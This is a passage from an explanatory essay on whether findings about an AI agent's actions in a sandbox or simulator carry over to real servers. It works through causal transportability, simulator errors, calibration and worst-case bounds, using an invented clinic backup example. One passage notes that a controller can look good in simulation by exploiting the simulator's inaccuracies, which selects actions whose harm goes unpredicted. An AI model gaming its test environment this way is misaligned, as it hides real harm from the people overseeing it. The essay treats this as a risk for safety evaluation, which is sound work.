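Splitting the nights by overrun first gives P∗(z | do(x)), the real rate of overruns when someone makes the job run, which again involves an intervention in the real environment. P∗(z | x), the rate of overruns on nights when the job happened to run, can replace it only if nothing confounds the job and the overruns. If the agent has run the job mostly on days with little to delete, the job will look safer in the records than it is. If the factors behind the agent's choices were never recorded, Bareinboim and Pearl show that the effect isn't transportable at all.

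Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a drug that affects heart disease partly through cholesterol, in a population whose cholesterol now responds differently to the drug. In that example, the records include many people who took the drug. The clinic's owners would need data from real nights when the job ran, which is what they wanted to avoid. Pearl and Bareinboim mention that investigators can sometimes run a second experiment to measure the effect on the intermediate variable alone. The clinic's owners could run the job on the real servers at ten in the morning, hours away from any backup, and time it. This is safe only if overrunning is the one way the job can do harm, and the timing applies to the night only if the job takes as long then as it does in the morning.

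The formulas can also combine results from more than one copy. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes breaking an effect into parts and taking each part from a study that gets it right. The owners might use the sandbox to learn how the backup program reacts to an overrun, and a simulator of the clinic's file system to learn how long deletion takes, even if neither copy could supply the whole answer.

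### The shared disk on the diagram

Because logs and backups share a disk at the clinic but not in the sandbox, the real graph has an arrow that the sandbox lacks. The definition of a selection diagram assumes that both environments have the same graph, but Pearl and Bareinboim add in a footnote that one can start from the real environment's graph and mark the differences on that. (They leave aside the reverse case, where the copy has arrows that reality lacks.)

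If the owners draw log detail, log size and the backup, the combined graph is log detail → log size → backup. Log size affects the backup at the clinic but not in the sandbox, so the selection node has to point to the backup. Reweighting can't correct for this difference, because the earlier formulas took the backup's failure rate under given conditions from the sandbox, and that rate is different at the clinic.

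The clinic's records might still provide an answer. If the agent had chosen its logging level without regard to anything that affects backups, the owners could compare real nights with and without detailed logging, but the sandbox experiments would add nothing to that comparison.

Even that fails when there is a hidden confounder. Suppose the agent has used detailed logging only on quiet days, the records don't show which days were quiet, and every real backup has completed. Detailed logging may be harmless at the clinic, or it may fill the disk on busy days, when the agent has never used it. Both possibilities fit all the sandbox experiments and real records, but if someone made the agent use detailed logging every day, backups would start to fail only in the second case.

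An effect is transportable only if every pair of models that fits the diagram and the available data gives the same answer. Bareinboim and Pearl use this definition to prove that the arrangement just described, an action and an outcome with a hidden common cause and a selection node on the outcome, is the smallest in which transport is impossible. Let s be 0 in the copy and 1 in reality, let U be a hidden coin toss, and let X equal U unless someone intervenes. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The outcome follows one of two rules:

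- Y = (X ⊕ U) ⊕ s
- Y = 1 if s = 1, and otherwise X ⊕ U

In the copy, both rules reduce to X ⊕ U, so every experiment there gives the same result under both. In reality, X always equals U unless someone intervenes, and both rules give Y = 1 every time. But if someone sets X to 1, the upper rule gives Y = 1 half the time, while the lower rule gives Y = 1 every time.

The owners can avoid this problem by drawing a more detailed graph. If they add free space on the backup's disk, the path becomes log size → free space → backup, and the selection node moves to free space, because the backup program probably reacts to a full disk the same way everywhere. They can then use the formula for an intermediate variable, taking the failure rate at each level of free space from a sandbox with a small disk, and the effect of logging on free space from the clinic. They would still need some real nights with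 detailed logging, but the disk fills gradually, so they could watch the free space for a few days and stop long before it ran out.

All of this assumes they know about the shared disk. If they don't, they will draw the sandbox's graph, with no selection node on the backup and no path to it from logging. They will correctly derive from that graph that logging has no effect at the clinic.

### Why "no path" takes more assumptions

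Suppose the sandbox experiments find the path database restart → database online → backup completes. The path exists at the clinic only if the real database goes offline when it restarts and the real backup needs the database. An engineer could check both mechanisms in an afternoon without restarting anything. Even if the path exists, a restart might do no harm, perhaps because the real backup program waits for the database to return. In that case, the owners would only have been more careful than necessary.

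Now suppose the owners draw 20 variables and find that an action affects four of them, none of which is the backup. The action and those four make five variables, which leaves 15 others. To conclude that the action can't reach the backup at the clinic, the owners need to rule out a real arrow from any of the five to any of the 15, or up to 75 arrows. They can skip arrows into variables that have no route onward to the backup. But they also have to rule out every route through variables they haven't drawn, and they can't count those routes.

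In a selection diagram, a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it means that one variable definitely does not respond to another, while an arrow means only that it may. An owner who isn't sure whether logs can affect backups should therefore draw the arrow, although fewer effects will then be transportable. Leaving an arrow out requires evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the clinic's own records or an inventory of what its programs share.

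A finding of no effect can carry over more easily than a finding of some effect. If the clean-up job doesn't change the failure rate at either low or high load, it won't change it at any mixture of the two, so the owners don't need to know how busy the clinic is. But the effect must be zero at each level of load, not just on average. Suppose the job lowers the failure rate by 1 percentage point on low-load nights, because it frees some space, and raises it by 9 points on high-load nights. In the sandbox, where load is high on 10 per cent of nights, these effects cancel (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 9 = 0). At the clinic, where load is high on half of the nights, the job raises the failure rate by 4 points on average.

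Finding no effect in the copy justifies concluding that there is no effect in reality if two requirements are met. First, the effect was zero under each of the background conditions whose frequency differs between the two environments. Second, every mechanism that could carry the action's influence to the protected quantity works the same way in both, with no arrow missing from the copy's causal graph. The owners can meet the first requirement by choosing their runs well, but they need knowledge of the real servers for the second.

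### The case for stable mechanisms

Anyone who uses a simulator or sandbox to learn about the real environment assumes that most of its mechanisms match the real ones. Machine learning researchers call a version of this assumption the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. It holds that when a system changes, or when one moves between similar systems, usually only a few of the causal mechanisms change.

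The busier clinic shows why people find it plausible. Only the mechanism that sets the load differed there, but the failure rate on nights with the job rose from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent, and the share of those failures that fell on high-load nights rose from 69 to 95 per cent. Someone who had recorded only those statistics would think that the whole system had changed, even though the backup's response to the job at each load was the same in both places.

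The hypothesis is unusually well supported in a sandbox because a sandbox runs the same programs as the real servers. A simulator's developers rewrote every mechanism, and each rewrite could introduce a different error.

Even for a sandbox, the hypothesis doesn't identify which mechanisms changed. If two of 20 mechanisms differ, there are 190 possible pairs, and which pair it is matters a great deal to the owners of a protected quantity. The differences also aren't random, since a sandbox's builders are especially likely to cut connections to things like backups.

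Whether a change counts as sparse also depends on which variables are in the graph. The clinic's different disk layout changes only one mechanism if free space is a variable, but otherwise it changes the mechanism of every program that writes to the disk. If the number of database entries is a variable, the database restart that was quick in the sandbox and slow at the clinic has the same mechanism in both places. But someone who hasn't tried the sandbox with millions of entries knows that mechanism only for small databases.

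### Equal rates or equal ratios

Reweighting requires the failure rate at a given load to be the same in the copy as in reality, both with and without the clean-up job. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) consider this a very strong assumption in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*. Clinical researchers have traditionally assumed only that some measure of the effect is the same, for example that a drug doubles the risk in both populations, even if the underlying risks differ.

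The owners can check half of the stronger assumption. If the job has never run at the clinic, the records there show the real failure rate without the job at each load. Suppose that rate is 0.5 per cent at low load and 10 per cent at high load in the sandbox, but 1 and 15 per cent at the clinic. Something besides load must then differ between the sandbox and the clinic, so the 10.5 per cent is no longer justified.

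They could instead carry over a measure of the effect. In the sandbox the job doubles the failure rate, from 0.5 to 1 per cent at low load and from 10 to 20 per cent at high load. If it also doubles the clinic's rates, the backup will fail on 2 per cent of low-load nights and 30 per cent of high-load nights, or 16 per cent overall. But they could equally carry over the share of otherwise successful backups that still succeed when the job runs, which is 99.5 per cent at low load and 88.9 per cent at high load. The predicted overall failure rate would then be 13 per cent.

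Huitfeldt and colleagues prefer this second measure for harmful exposures because it can be derived from an account of what happens to individuals. If nights with a hidden feature that makes the job ruin the backup are equally common in both places, the share of surviving backups is also equal. This assumes that the job never saves a backup that would otherwise have failed, but a clean-up job that frees disk space might well save one. They conclude that the choice between these approaches must rest on expert judgement about which assumption is closest to the truth in the case at hand.

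### Copies that are coarser than reality

So far the copy and the clinic have had the same variables, but many simulators are coarser. For example, the real servers hold two million files, and a simulator may keep only their total size in gigabytes. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one.

The definition of exact abstraction uses two translations. The first, τ, turns a detailed state into a coarse one, here by adding up the file sizes. The second, ω, turns an action on the detailed system into an action on the coarse one, so "delete these 3,000 files" becomes "reduce the total by 40 gigabytes". The coarse model is an exact abstraction if, for every action under consideration, acting on the real servers and then adding up the file sizes gives the same distribution of results as translating the action and carrying it out in the simulator.

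A causal finding can fail to carry over however well someone tunes the simulator. In a simulator that tracks only total disk use, deleting 40 gigabytes of old logs is the same action as deleting 40 gigabytes of earlier backups. If the nightly backup stores only changes since the last one, the two deletions affect it very differently, and the simulator would need at least one more variable to be right about both.

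Exact abstractions are rare, so Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, measure how far a coarse model is from being exact. They compare the two distributions for each action and average the differences, weighting actions by how much they matter to the user. An average suits a policymaker choosing among similar options, but it is less suitable for a protected quantity because, as Dyer and colleagues acknowledge, a low average can hide a large error on a particular action. A model could be accurate for 99 actions and badly wrong about the one that deletes the backups. Earlier work on abstraction used the largest error over all actions, which is the safer measure here.

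Their experiment simulated an epidemic on a grid, where each cell is a person who can catch the disease from neighbours. They trained three kinds of surrogate, each a model that needs less compute than the simulation and predicts only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. They trained one version of each surrogate on runs with various infection rates but no lockdowns, and the other also on runs in which a lockdown stopped all transmission for a few steps. The table gives the mean squared error in their units, and lower is better.

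| Surrogate | Trained with lockdowns: error on tests that include lockdowns | Trained without: same tests | Trained with lockdowns: error on tests without them | Trained without: same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations plus neural network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Neural network only | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

On runs without lockdowns, the surrogates trained without them were more accurate in all three cases, so anyone choosing a model by how well it reproduced ordinary behaviour would have picked them. But they were worse at predicting the effects of a lockdown, by a factor of three to 14. In one run that Dyer and colleagues plot, such a surrogate predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, when in the full simulator it cut them sharply. The remedy was to include the relevant interventions in the training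 data. The researchers could do this because the detailed system was itself a simulator, and the experiment doesn't show whether either model resembles a real epidemic. The clinic's owners can use the method to replace a slow sandbox with a fast simulator, but they can't train a simulator on interventions that they dare not make on the real servers.

### From a yes or no to an interval

Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm either returns a formula or reports failure. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, try to provide useful results when the algorithm fails, and also when there are no records of the real environment. They treat the copy and the real environment as two models with the same level of detail and look for a single map that turns the results of each intervention in one into the results of the same intervention in the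 other. If an exact map exists, every causal effect carries over. This is a stricter requirement than having a separate formula for each effect, since each effect may have its own formula even when no single map works for all of them.

Usually only an approximate map exists. In that case, Felekis and colleagues calculate an interval around the transported value, wide enough to allow for error in the map and changes in the mechanisms and chance factors. The user has to state which mechanisms may differ and by how much. For the working method, they assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so a change in a mechanism is a change in the weights.

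They tested it on an action and an outcome with a hidden common cause and a changed outcome mechanism, the arrangement for which transport is impossible. The true weight had increased by 0.5. With an allowance of 0.2 in either direction, the tighter of their two intervals missed one of the effects, because its upper limit was 1.72 and the true value was 1.80. An allowance of 0.5 or more made the interval wide enough to include the true value. When they kept the allowance at 0.2 but centred it on an expected increase of 0.5, the interval included both of the effects they tested, though this was a favourable case because the expected increase was exactly the real one.

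In another test they gave the method no data from the target and drew 100 possible targets at random. When the allowance matched the changes, the tighter interval contained the targets' true values and was two to four times narrower than the more general interval. When the changes were up to 0.5 but the allowance was only 0.2, it contained the true value for 61 per cent of the targets on one effect and 89 per cent on the other. The guarantee therefore depends on the stated allowance, and a user who underestimates how much reality differs gets an interval that looks precise but is too narrow.

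Felekis and colleagues also take the causal graph as shared, so their intervals allow for arrows that become stronger or weaker, but not for arrows missing from the graph. An owner who suspects a connection between logs and backups could add an arrow for it, give it a strength of zero in the copy, and state how strong it might be at the clinic. The claim that logging has no effect on the backup would then become an upper limit on that effect, which the owners could compare with the number of failed backups they are willing to accept.

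## How a simulator gets causal structure wrong

Developers decide what to put in a simulator, what to leave out and what to simplify, and each decision can add, remove or distort a causal arrow. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting errors by where they arise: in the physics, the sensors, the motors and their controllers, or the design of the whole system. For example, messages that arrive instantly in a simulator may arrive late on a real robot, or not at all.

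Classifying simulator errors by their effect on the influence graph is more useful to someone guarding a protected quantity. An error in a simulated motor may only make the robot a little slow, or it may hide a causal path to something that must not break. The robot examples below draw on the review, and the clinic examples are invented.

| Error | In a robot simulator | In a simulator of the clinic's servers |
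|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Friction is too low, so the robot overshoots | Compressing logs takes 4 gigabytes of memory instead of 6 |
| Omitted variable | There is no battery, so fast movements never lower the voltage | There is no shared disk, so logs never use up the backup's space |
| Omitted arrow | Load and arm shape are both present, but load never bends the arm | Log size and search speed are both present, but large logs never slow a search |
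| Varying quantity held constant | Joints never wear out or heat up | The number of patient records never grows |
| Hidden cause averaged out | Debris and slippery patches become random noise | A network fault that lasts for days becomes a 10 per cent chance of failure each night |
| Arrow only in the simulator | Simplified contact creates forces that real objects don't exert | Programs wait in a single queue, so every job delays the backup |

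### Which errors hide harm

Leaving out a variable or an arrow can remove the whole path from an action to the protected quantity. For example, a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load by an amount that varies with temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues say that developers rarely model this because it is so complicated. A simulated robot can therefore accelerate hard and keep its full strength, while a real one may briefly be too weak to hold what it is carrying. If the protected quantity is the robot's grip, the simulator is missing the path acceleration → voltage → torque → grip.

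A simulator that holds constant a quantity that varies in deployment can hide a causal path as completely as one that leaves the quantity out. The error is easier to correct than an omission, because the simulator already has a setting for the quantity that someone can change.

A wrong parameter can also make a harmful action look safe if the harm occurs only past a threshold. For example, the backup, the log compression and the index rebuild each needed 6 gigabytes of memory, a total of 18 on a server with 16. If a simulator assumes the compression needs only 4 gigabytes, the three programs fit exactly and the backup keeps running. The simulator still includes the causal arrow from compression to free memory, but no experiment with these three programs will show that compression can affect the backup.

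A simulator that averages out a hidden cause can make failures look independent when they are not. Suppose the agent wants to save space by deleting all backups more than two nights old. If each backup in the simulator has a separate 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both remaining backups failed is 1 per cent. But if real failures come from network faults that last for days, a failure one night might have a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another the next night. The chance that both remaining backups failed is then 6 per cent, even though the overall failure rate can still be 10 per cent.

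A causal arrow that exists only in the simulator usually makes the owners too cautious. But if its effect is protective, it hides harm, as when the simulated backup program retries after a failure and the real one doesn't. Conversely, real robots often have safety mechanisms that simulators lack, such as virtual walls or a gradual stop when messages go missing, so some actions are less dangerous in reality than in the simulator.

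These errors matter more when an agent uses the simulator to choose its actions. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller can perform well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. An agent that tries a thousand actions and keeps the best one is likely to pick an action whose harm the simulator fails to predict, even if it predicts the effects of most of the others correctly.

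### A perfect fit with a missing cause

Developers often set a simulator's parameters by calibration, which *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) defines as fitting a model to observed data by adjusting its parameters. Calibration can make a simulator appear accurate even when it leaves out a cause.

Suppose the clinic's backup is delayed by X + 2W minutes, where X is the number of batch jobs running and W is the number of users still logged in. Under the current schedule, the agent runs one batch job for each logged-in user, so W always equals X. The records show a delay of 9 minutes with 3 jobs, 15 minutes with 5 and 24 minutes with 8. The simulator's developers haven't thought of logged-in users, so they assume the delay is proportional to X. They fit the constant to the records and get 3, and the simulator reproduces the delay on every recorded night exactly.

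It is wrong about both variables. One more job, with the same users, really adds 1 minute instead of 3. One more user adds 2 minutes, and the simulator gives users no effect at all. Say the backup fails if the delay is more than 20 minutes:

- On a night with 5 jobs and 5 users, 4 more users log in and the agent starts no jobs for them. The simulator still predicts a delay of 15 minutes, but the real delay is 5 + 2 × 9 = 23 minutes, and the backup fails.
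- On a night with 8 jobs and 8 users, the agent cancels 2 jobs to protect the backup. The simulator predicts 18 minutes, but the real delay is 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 minutes, and the backup fails again.

The second case shows that an exaggerated effect can be dangerous too, if someone relies on the action as a precaution.

The developers could not detect the mistake from the fit. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a correction to a model if the errors left after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern, but here no errors are left. Ten more years of records would fit equally well if the schedule stayed the same. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in dynamics as an average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. By that measure, the simulator has no gap as long as the clinic keeps its schedule.

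Adding W to the simulator wouldn't be enough either. If the delay is aX + bW, any a and b that add up to 3 will fit the records, including a = 3 and b = 0. The developers would at least know that a and b were still undetermined, and records from a single night with different numbers of jobs and users would be enough to determine them.

The same difficulty arises in simulating robots. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that when a robot pushes a block across a table, the resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough surface or both. A simulator can predict the next push correctly with any of these explanations, but they lead to different predictions of what will happen when the robot lifts the block.

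### Model discrepancy

Statisticians call the difference between reality and a simulator's output model discrepancy. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes an observation z as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator, x the conditions people control, θ the parameters, δ the discrepancy and ε the measurement error. Ordinary calibration leaves out δ, so it adjusts the parameters to compensate.

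O'Hagan's simplest example is a machine that turns effort into work. In the simulator, work is effort multiplied by a fixed efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65 at very low effort, but the real machine loses more to friction as effort rises. O'Hagan fitted the simulator to artificial observations of the machine at efforts between 2 and 6. The estimated efficiency was 0.533 (standard error 0.023) with 11 observations and 0.528 (standard error 0.007) with 91. The extra data made the wrong estimate more precise, which moved the true value from 5 standard errors away to 17.

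Another example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. When O'Hagan fitted a simplified simulator to early readings only, it predicted that the temperature would peak at time 5.0, but the real peak came at 2.24. Fitting it to readings from both sides of the peak improved the prediction to 2.52, but the estimate of the initial heating rate worsened from 10.57 to 12.77, when the true rate was 10. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a simulator's parameters have their true values.

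Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates the discrepancy together with the parameters, treating it as an unknown smooth function. For the machine, this gave good predictions within the range of the data, and better ones with more observations. But the estimated efficiency still missed the true value, and predictions far outside the range were unreliable. The underlying problem is that any parameter values can match reality when combined with the right discrepancy. At the clinic, a coefficient of 3 with no discrepancy fits the records, and so does a coefficient of 1 with a discrepancy of 2X.

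The correction can work better than this. In an example from *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), simply minimising the error gave an estimate of 0.25 for a parameter whose true value was 0, while a Bayesian analysis that allowed for discrepancy put it close to 0. But the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the discrepancy. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they used realistic assumptions. O'Hagan's slides suggest assuming that the discrepancy is zero at no effort and becomes increasingly negative as effort rises, which requires knowing that much about friction before looking at the data.

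The clinic could estimate the discrepancy perfectly as a function of X and still learn nothing about users. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) notes that modellers commonly build the discrepancy model from the simulator's inputs, which can miss some of the bias. It proposes including intermediate variables as well, but acknowledges there is no established way to choose them.

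Recent work still has to bring in outside knowledge. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, separate the discrepancy that would remain at the true parameter values from the discrepancy caused by using wrong ones. They prove that their model can identify the true values if, among other things, the user specifies the average remaining discrepancy over chosen ranges of conditions, with zero as the default when nothing better is known. In a test on mirrors for chip-making machines, their method predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in the training data much better than existing methods did. At the clinic, though, the default would be wrong because the true coefficient of 1 leaves a discrepancy of 2X, which doesn't average to zero. The method would give 3 instead.

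### Parameters that are wrong on purpose

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*, argue that wrong parameter values can be useful. They borrow renormalisation from physics, where a few adjusted parameters account for the effects of details that a theory leaves out. They urge roboticists to do this deliberately when a more detailed simulator would be too slow or expensive.

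A clear example is a common controller for a robot's joint, which applies a torque equal to K_P times the error in the joint's position plus K_D times the error in its velocity. A simulator updates in small steps, so its controller always works with a slightly old position and velocity. If the delay is δt, the old position is approximately q − δt·v and the old velocity is approximately v − δt·a, where q, v and a are the joint's current position, velocity and acceleration.

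Putting these into the equation of motion shows that the simulated joint behaves as if K_D were smaller by δt·K_P and its inertia J were smaller by δt·K_D. To match the real joint, the simulator therefore needs approximately

K_D(simulator) = K_D(real) + δt·K_P

J(simulator) = J(measured) + δt·K_D(real)

The commands also need a small correction when the target is moving. With K_P = 100, K_D = 2, a measured inertia of 0.05 and a delay of 2 milliseconds, the simulator's inertia should be 0.054. This value is 8 per cent too high for the joint itself, but it makes the simulated motion more accurate.

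Sun and colleagues find the same principle in other researchers' work. In one project, a robot arm learned to tie a knot by swinging a rope, using a simulator that replaced the rope with a short chain of point masses. The chain's overall motion was wrong, but the researchers focused on the rope's state when it first touched itself and used real trials to correct the arm's commands. The arm succeeded with all seven ropes they tried. In another project, researchers simulated a robotic fish without simulating the water. They fitted five coefficients to two real swims, and the same coefficients predicted forward swimming at frequencies they had not used for fitting.

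Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which a model that was most accurate around successful behaviour led to better control than one trained to be equally accurate everywhere.

Whether effective parameters can be used to answer a causal question depends on why the omitted variable has varied with the others. The water around the robotic fish moves because the fish moves, so a given stroke meets similar resistance each time. At the clinic, users log in first and the agent starts batch jobs to match, so making it start an extra job adds no user session and increases the delay by 1 minute. The clinic's coefficient of 3 would be right if each job logged in its own user, because an extra job would then add a session and increase the delay by 3 minutes, but the records would be identical in both cases.

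An effective parameter can therefore give the right total effect of an action if the omitted variables respond to that action as they did in the data, but it can't give the effect of changing an omitted variable directly. For example, the fish simulator can't predict how a current in the pool would affect the fish, and the clinic's simulator can't predict how extra users would affect the backup.

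Sun and colleagues tell users to validate the fitted parameters under new conditions, and to add parameters or improve the simulator if the predictions fail. This is sensible, but variables that used to change together have to change separately in the new conditions. A night with 20 jobs and 20 users would be new to the clinic, yet the simulator would correctly predict a delay of 60 minutes even with the wrong causal structure.

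### Domain randomisation

Developers can train a robot on a wide range of parameter values instead of looking for the right ones, an approach called domain randomisation. They vary settings such as mass, friction, lighting, sensor noise and delays from run to run, so that the controller learns to cope with the whole range. If the real values lie within that range, developers don't need to measure them exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the approach with some of the most impressive results in robotics, including dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and drone racing at the level of human champions.

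Domain randomisation works well against wrong parameter values. It also helps with quantities that a simulator would otherwise hold constant, such as wear in a joint, if the developers think to vary them.

Randomising a simulator's parameters doesn't add missing causes. The clinic's developers could randomise the coefficient of X between 0 and 5, which includes the true value of 1, but the number of users logged in would still have no effect in any version of the simulator. Adding random delays would help a little, because an agent trained with them might leave more time to spare. But those delays wouldn't get longer when more users logged in, so the agent would have no reason to be more careful on busy nights. To cover the missing effect properly, the developers would have to add the number of users to the simulator and randomise its coefficient too.

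Very wide ranges also have drawbacks. Yu and Liu (2026) point out in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* that experts have to choose the ranges, and that covering every combination of parameters and environments would take too many resources. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *What Went Wrong?* that a controller trained on a very wide range can also become overly cautious.

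### COMPASS

Huang and colleagues wanted to find the few parameters that were responsible for the sim-to-real gap and correct those. The simulation software they used lets developers change more than 400 parameters, and until then researchers had mostly relied on their own knowledge to decide which to adjust. Their method, COMPASS, learns a causal graph with arrows from the simulator's parameters to the differences between simulated and real trajectories, which are the paths that objects follow. It works in rounds:

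1. Train a controller in the simulator with the current parameter values.
2. Run the controller in the simulator and on the real robot, and measure the distance between the trajectories. Stop if the average distance is small enough.
3. Vary the parameters at random around their current values, run the simulator with each setting, and record how far each result is from the real trajectory.
4. Train a neural network to predict these distances from the parameters and the robot's actions. The network starts with an arrow from every parameter to every distance. Training penalises arrows, which removes those that don't improve the predictions enough.
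5. Use the network to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the predicted distance.
6. Start again with the new values, and vary only the parameters that still have arrows.

The main test used a small air-hockey table. A robot arm had to hit one puck into another so that the second avoided an obstacle, bounced off a wall and reached the goal. In another test, the robot had to choose the height from which to drop a ball so that it bounced off two plates into a basket. The results table shows how often controllers succeeded in reality, averaged over five controllers with ten attempts each. NPDR is an earlier method of estimating parameters by sampling.

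| Task | Adjustable parameters | Original simulator | NPDR | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey, low fan speed | 64 | 0% | 39% | 80% |
| Air hockey, high fan speed | 64 | 20% | 47% | 75% |
| Bouncing ball | 82 | 30% | 58% | 86% |

For the bouncing ball, COMPASS reduced the 82 parameters to four within two rounds: the ball's mass and damping, and the damping of each plate. In a third task, which Huang and colleagues ran only in simulation, a robot had to push a long block into position. COMPASS reduced 67 parameters to the block's mass, damping and sliding friction. Its controllers succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the best alternative.

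Correcting parameters alone produced these large improvements, but on the real air-hockey table more than half of the gap remained. The average distance between simulated and real trajectories fell from 7.60 to 4.02 at low fan speed and from 6.07 to 3.97 at high speed. A likely reason is the fan under the table, which lifts the pucks unevenly and with random variation that the simulator didn't model. COMPASS can change only the parameters that a simulator already has, so it can't add a missing variable or arrow. With the clinic's simulator, it would find no gap between the simulated and real delays and stop in the first round.

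A missing arrow in COMPASS's causal graph means only that the parameter made little difference to the trajectories in the data, not that it can't have an effect. When Huang and colleagues tested COMPASS between two versions of the air-hockey simulator, it found an arrow from the damping of only one of the four walls, because the pucks' starting positions sent them almost exclusively into that wall. The damping of the other walls would matter if someone aimed a puck at them.

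COMPASS doesn't necessarily find the true parameter values either. Huang and colleagues explain that several combinations may produce similar trajectories, and that the choice between them matters less if the aim is only to reduce the gap. This is reasonable for a robot that will keep playing the same game, but predicting what would happen if the table were replaced requires the true values.

Yu and Liu's more recent method estimates both the simulator's parameters and a residual, which is a learned correction for effects that calibration misses and for errors in the robot's terrain map. They tested it on a four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle, which had to drive a figure of eight over snow, mud and wet grass. All the controllers first learned to drive in simulation. Those trained further on real driving data alone completed 26 per cent of the runs, compared with 52 per cent for those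 trained further in a simulator with calibrated parameters and 70 per cent when that simulator also included the residual.

The calibrated parameters had a clear physical meaning. The estimated damping of the broken wheel averaged zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely. The residual is harder to interpret, because Yu and Liu had no true values to compare it with and had to judge it by how well the robot drove. A residual can correct a prediction without identifying the missing cause of the error. The clinic's owners would need to know that cause, because the agent might be able to change it.

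## Checking a simulator against the real system

The clinic's simulator reproduced the backup's delay on every recorded night but modeled the cause incorrectly, so the owners need a stricter check than fit to past data. They can search their records for results that a correct simulator would be very unlikely to produce. They can also run small trials on the real servers, if they can find ones that do not put the backup at risk.

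### What existing records leave open

Cornish and colleagues' standard of interventional correctness concerns how often each outcome would follow an action. To check a simulator's figure for the clean-up job, the owners would therefore need to know how every night would have gone if the job had run, but they don't know this for the nights when the agent skipped it.

Suppose their records cover 1,000 nights. The job ran on 700 of them, and the backup failed on 45 of those 700. On the 300 skipped nights, running the job might have ruined every backup or none. Both possibilities fit the records, and another million nights would not help if the agent kept skipping 30 per cent of them. Cornish and colleagues prove this in general. If the operator sometimes departs from a sequence of actions, different assumptions about what that sequence would have done on those occasions fit the data equally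 well, so data alone can never certify a twin.

An added assumption can fill the gap. The usual one is that there is no unmeasured confounding: apart from pure chance, the agent chose its actions using only information that is in the records. Say the clinic's records include the load on each night:

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Nights | 500 | 500 |
| Nights with the job | 500 | 200 |
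| Failures with the job | 5 (1%) | 40 (20%) |
| Failures without the job | – | 30 of 300 (10%) |

If only load influenced the agent's choice, the job would also have caused failures on 20 per cent of the 300 skipped nights. The failure rate with the job running every night would then be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, the same figure the owners got by reweighting the sandbox results for the clinic's load. But the agent may have had another reason to skip those nights, such as an engineer's warning about a slow disk, in which case the job might have done much more harm.

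The assumption is safe when someone has randomised the actions. Cornish and colleagues show that it also holds when the recorded state and the actions completely determine what happens next, which may be true of some simple machines but not of a busy server. In their example of how it can fail, hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and brake gently, but the data don't include the age of the pads, so hard braking looks effective. A twin that modelled only new pads would match the data well, while a twin that modelled both kinds correctly would appear to be wrong.

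### Refuting a simulator with worst-case bounds

Cornish and colleagues propose looking for cases in which a twin must be wrong, whatever the operator's reasons were. They build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Manski's method fills each gap in the records first with the best possible outcome and then with the worst. With the job always running, the clinic's failure rate would be 4.5 per cent if every skipped night would have gone well, and 34.5 per cent if every skipped night would have ended in failure. The true rate across all the nights in the records is somewhere in between.

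Before any adjustment for load, the sandbox's failure rate was 2.9 per cent. If the clinic's rate were the same with the job always running, we would expect at most about 29 nights in 1,000 on which the job ran and the backup failed. The chance of 45 or more such nights would be about 0.3 per cent by an exact binomial calculation, so the owners can reject 2.9 per cent as the clinic's rate. The calculation treats the nights as independent, so the evidence would be weaker if one long network fault had caused ten of the failures.

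The choice of test matters a good deal for a protected quantity that seldom fails. Cornish and colleagues mainly use a looser test, Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any outcome with a known range but ignores how rare failures are. It puts the lower limit for the clinic at 0.2 per cent, so it would not reject 2.9 per cent. The owners would need about 7,200 nights of similar records, or nearly 20 years, for the test to reject that figure.

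The reweighted figure of 10.5 per cent passes the test, but 6 per cent or 30 per cent would also pass, so the test does not confirm the figure.

A direct comparison with the records would have supported the wrong figure, 2.9 per cent. The backup failed on 45 of the 700 nights when the job ran, or 6.4 per cent, which is closer to 2.9 than to 10.5. That rate is misleading because it leaves out the skipped nights, all of which had high load.

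The gap between the bounds always equals the share of occasions when the operator did something else. If the job had run on only 20 of the 1,000 nights, with one failure, the bounds would be 0.1 and 98.1 per cent. Records are therefore least informative about the actions people avoid, which often include those they believe to be dangerous. The owners could show from records alone that the failure rate is below 5 per cent only if the job had run on more than 95 per cent of nights.

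The bounds are even wider for sequences of actions. If the agent decides independently each night and runs the job 70 per cent of the time, it runs the job on all seven nights in only 8 per cent of weeks. The bounds for a full week of nightly jobs would therefore be 92 percentage points apart.

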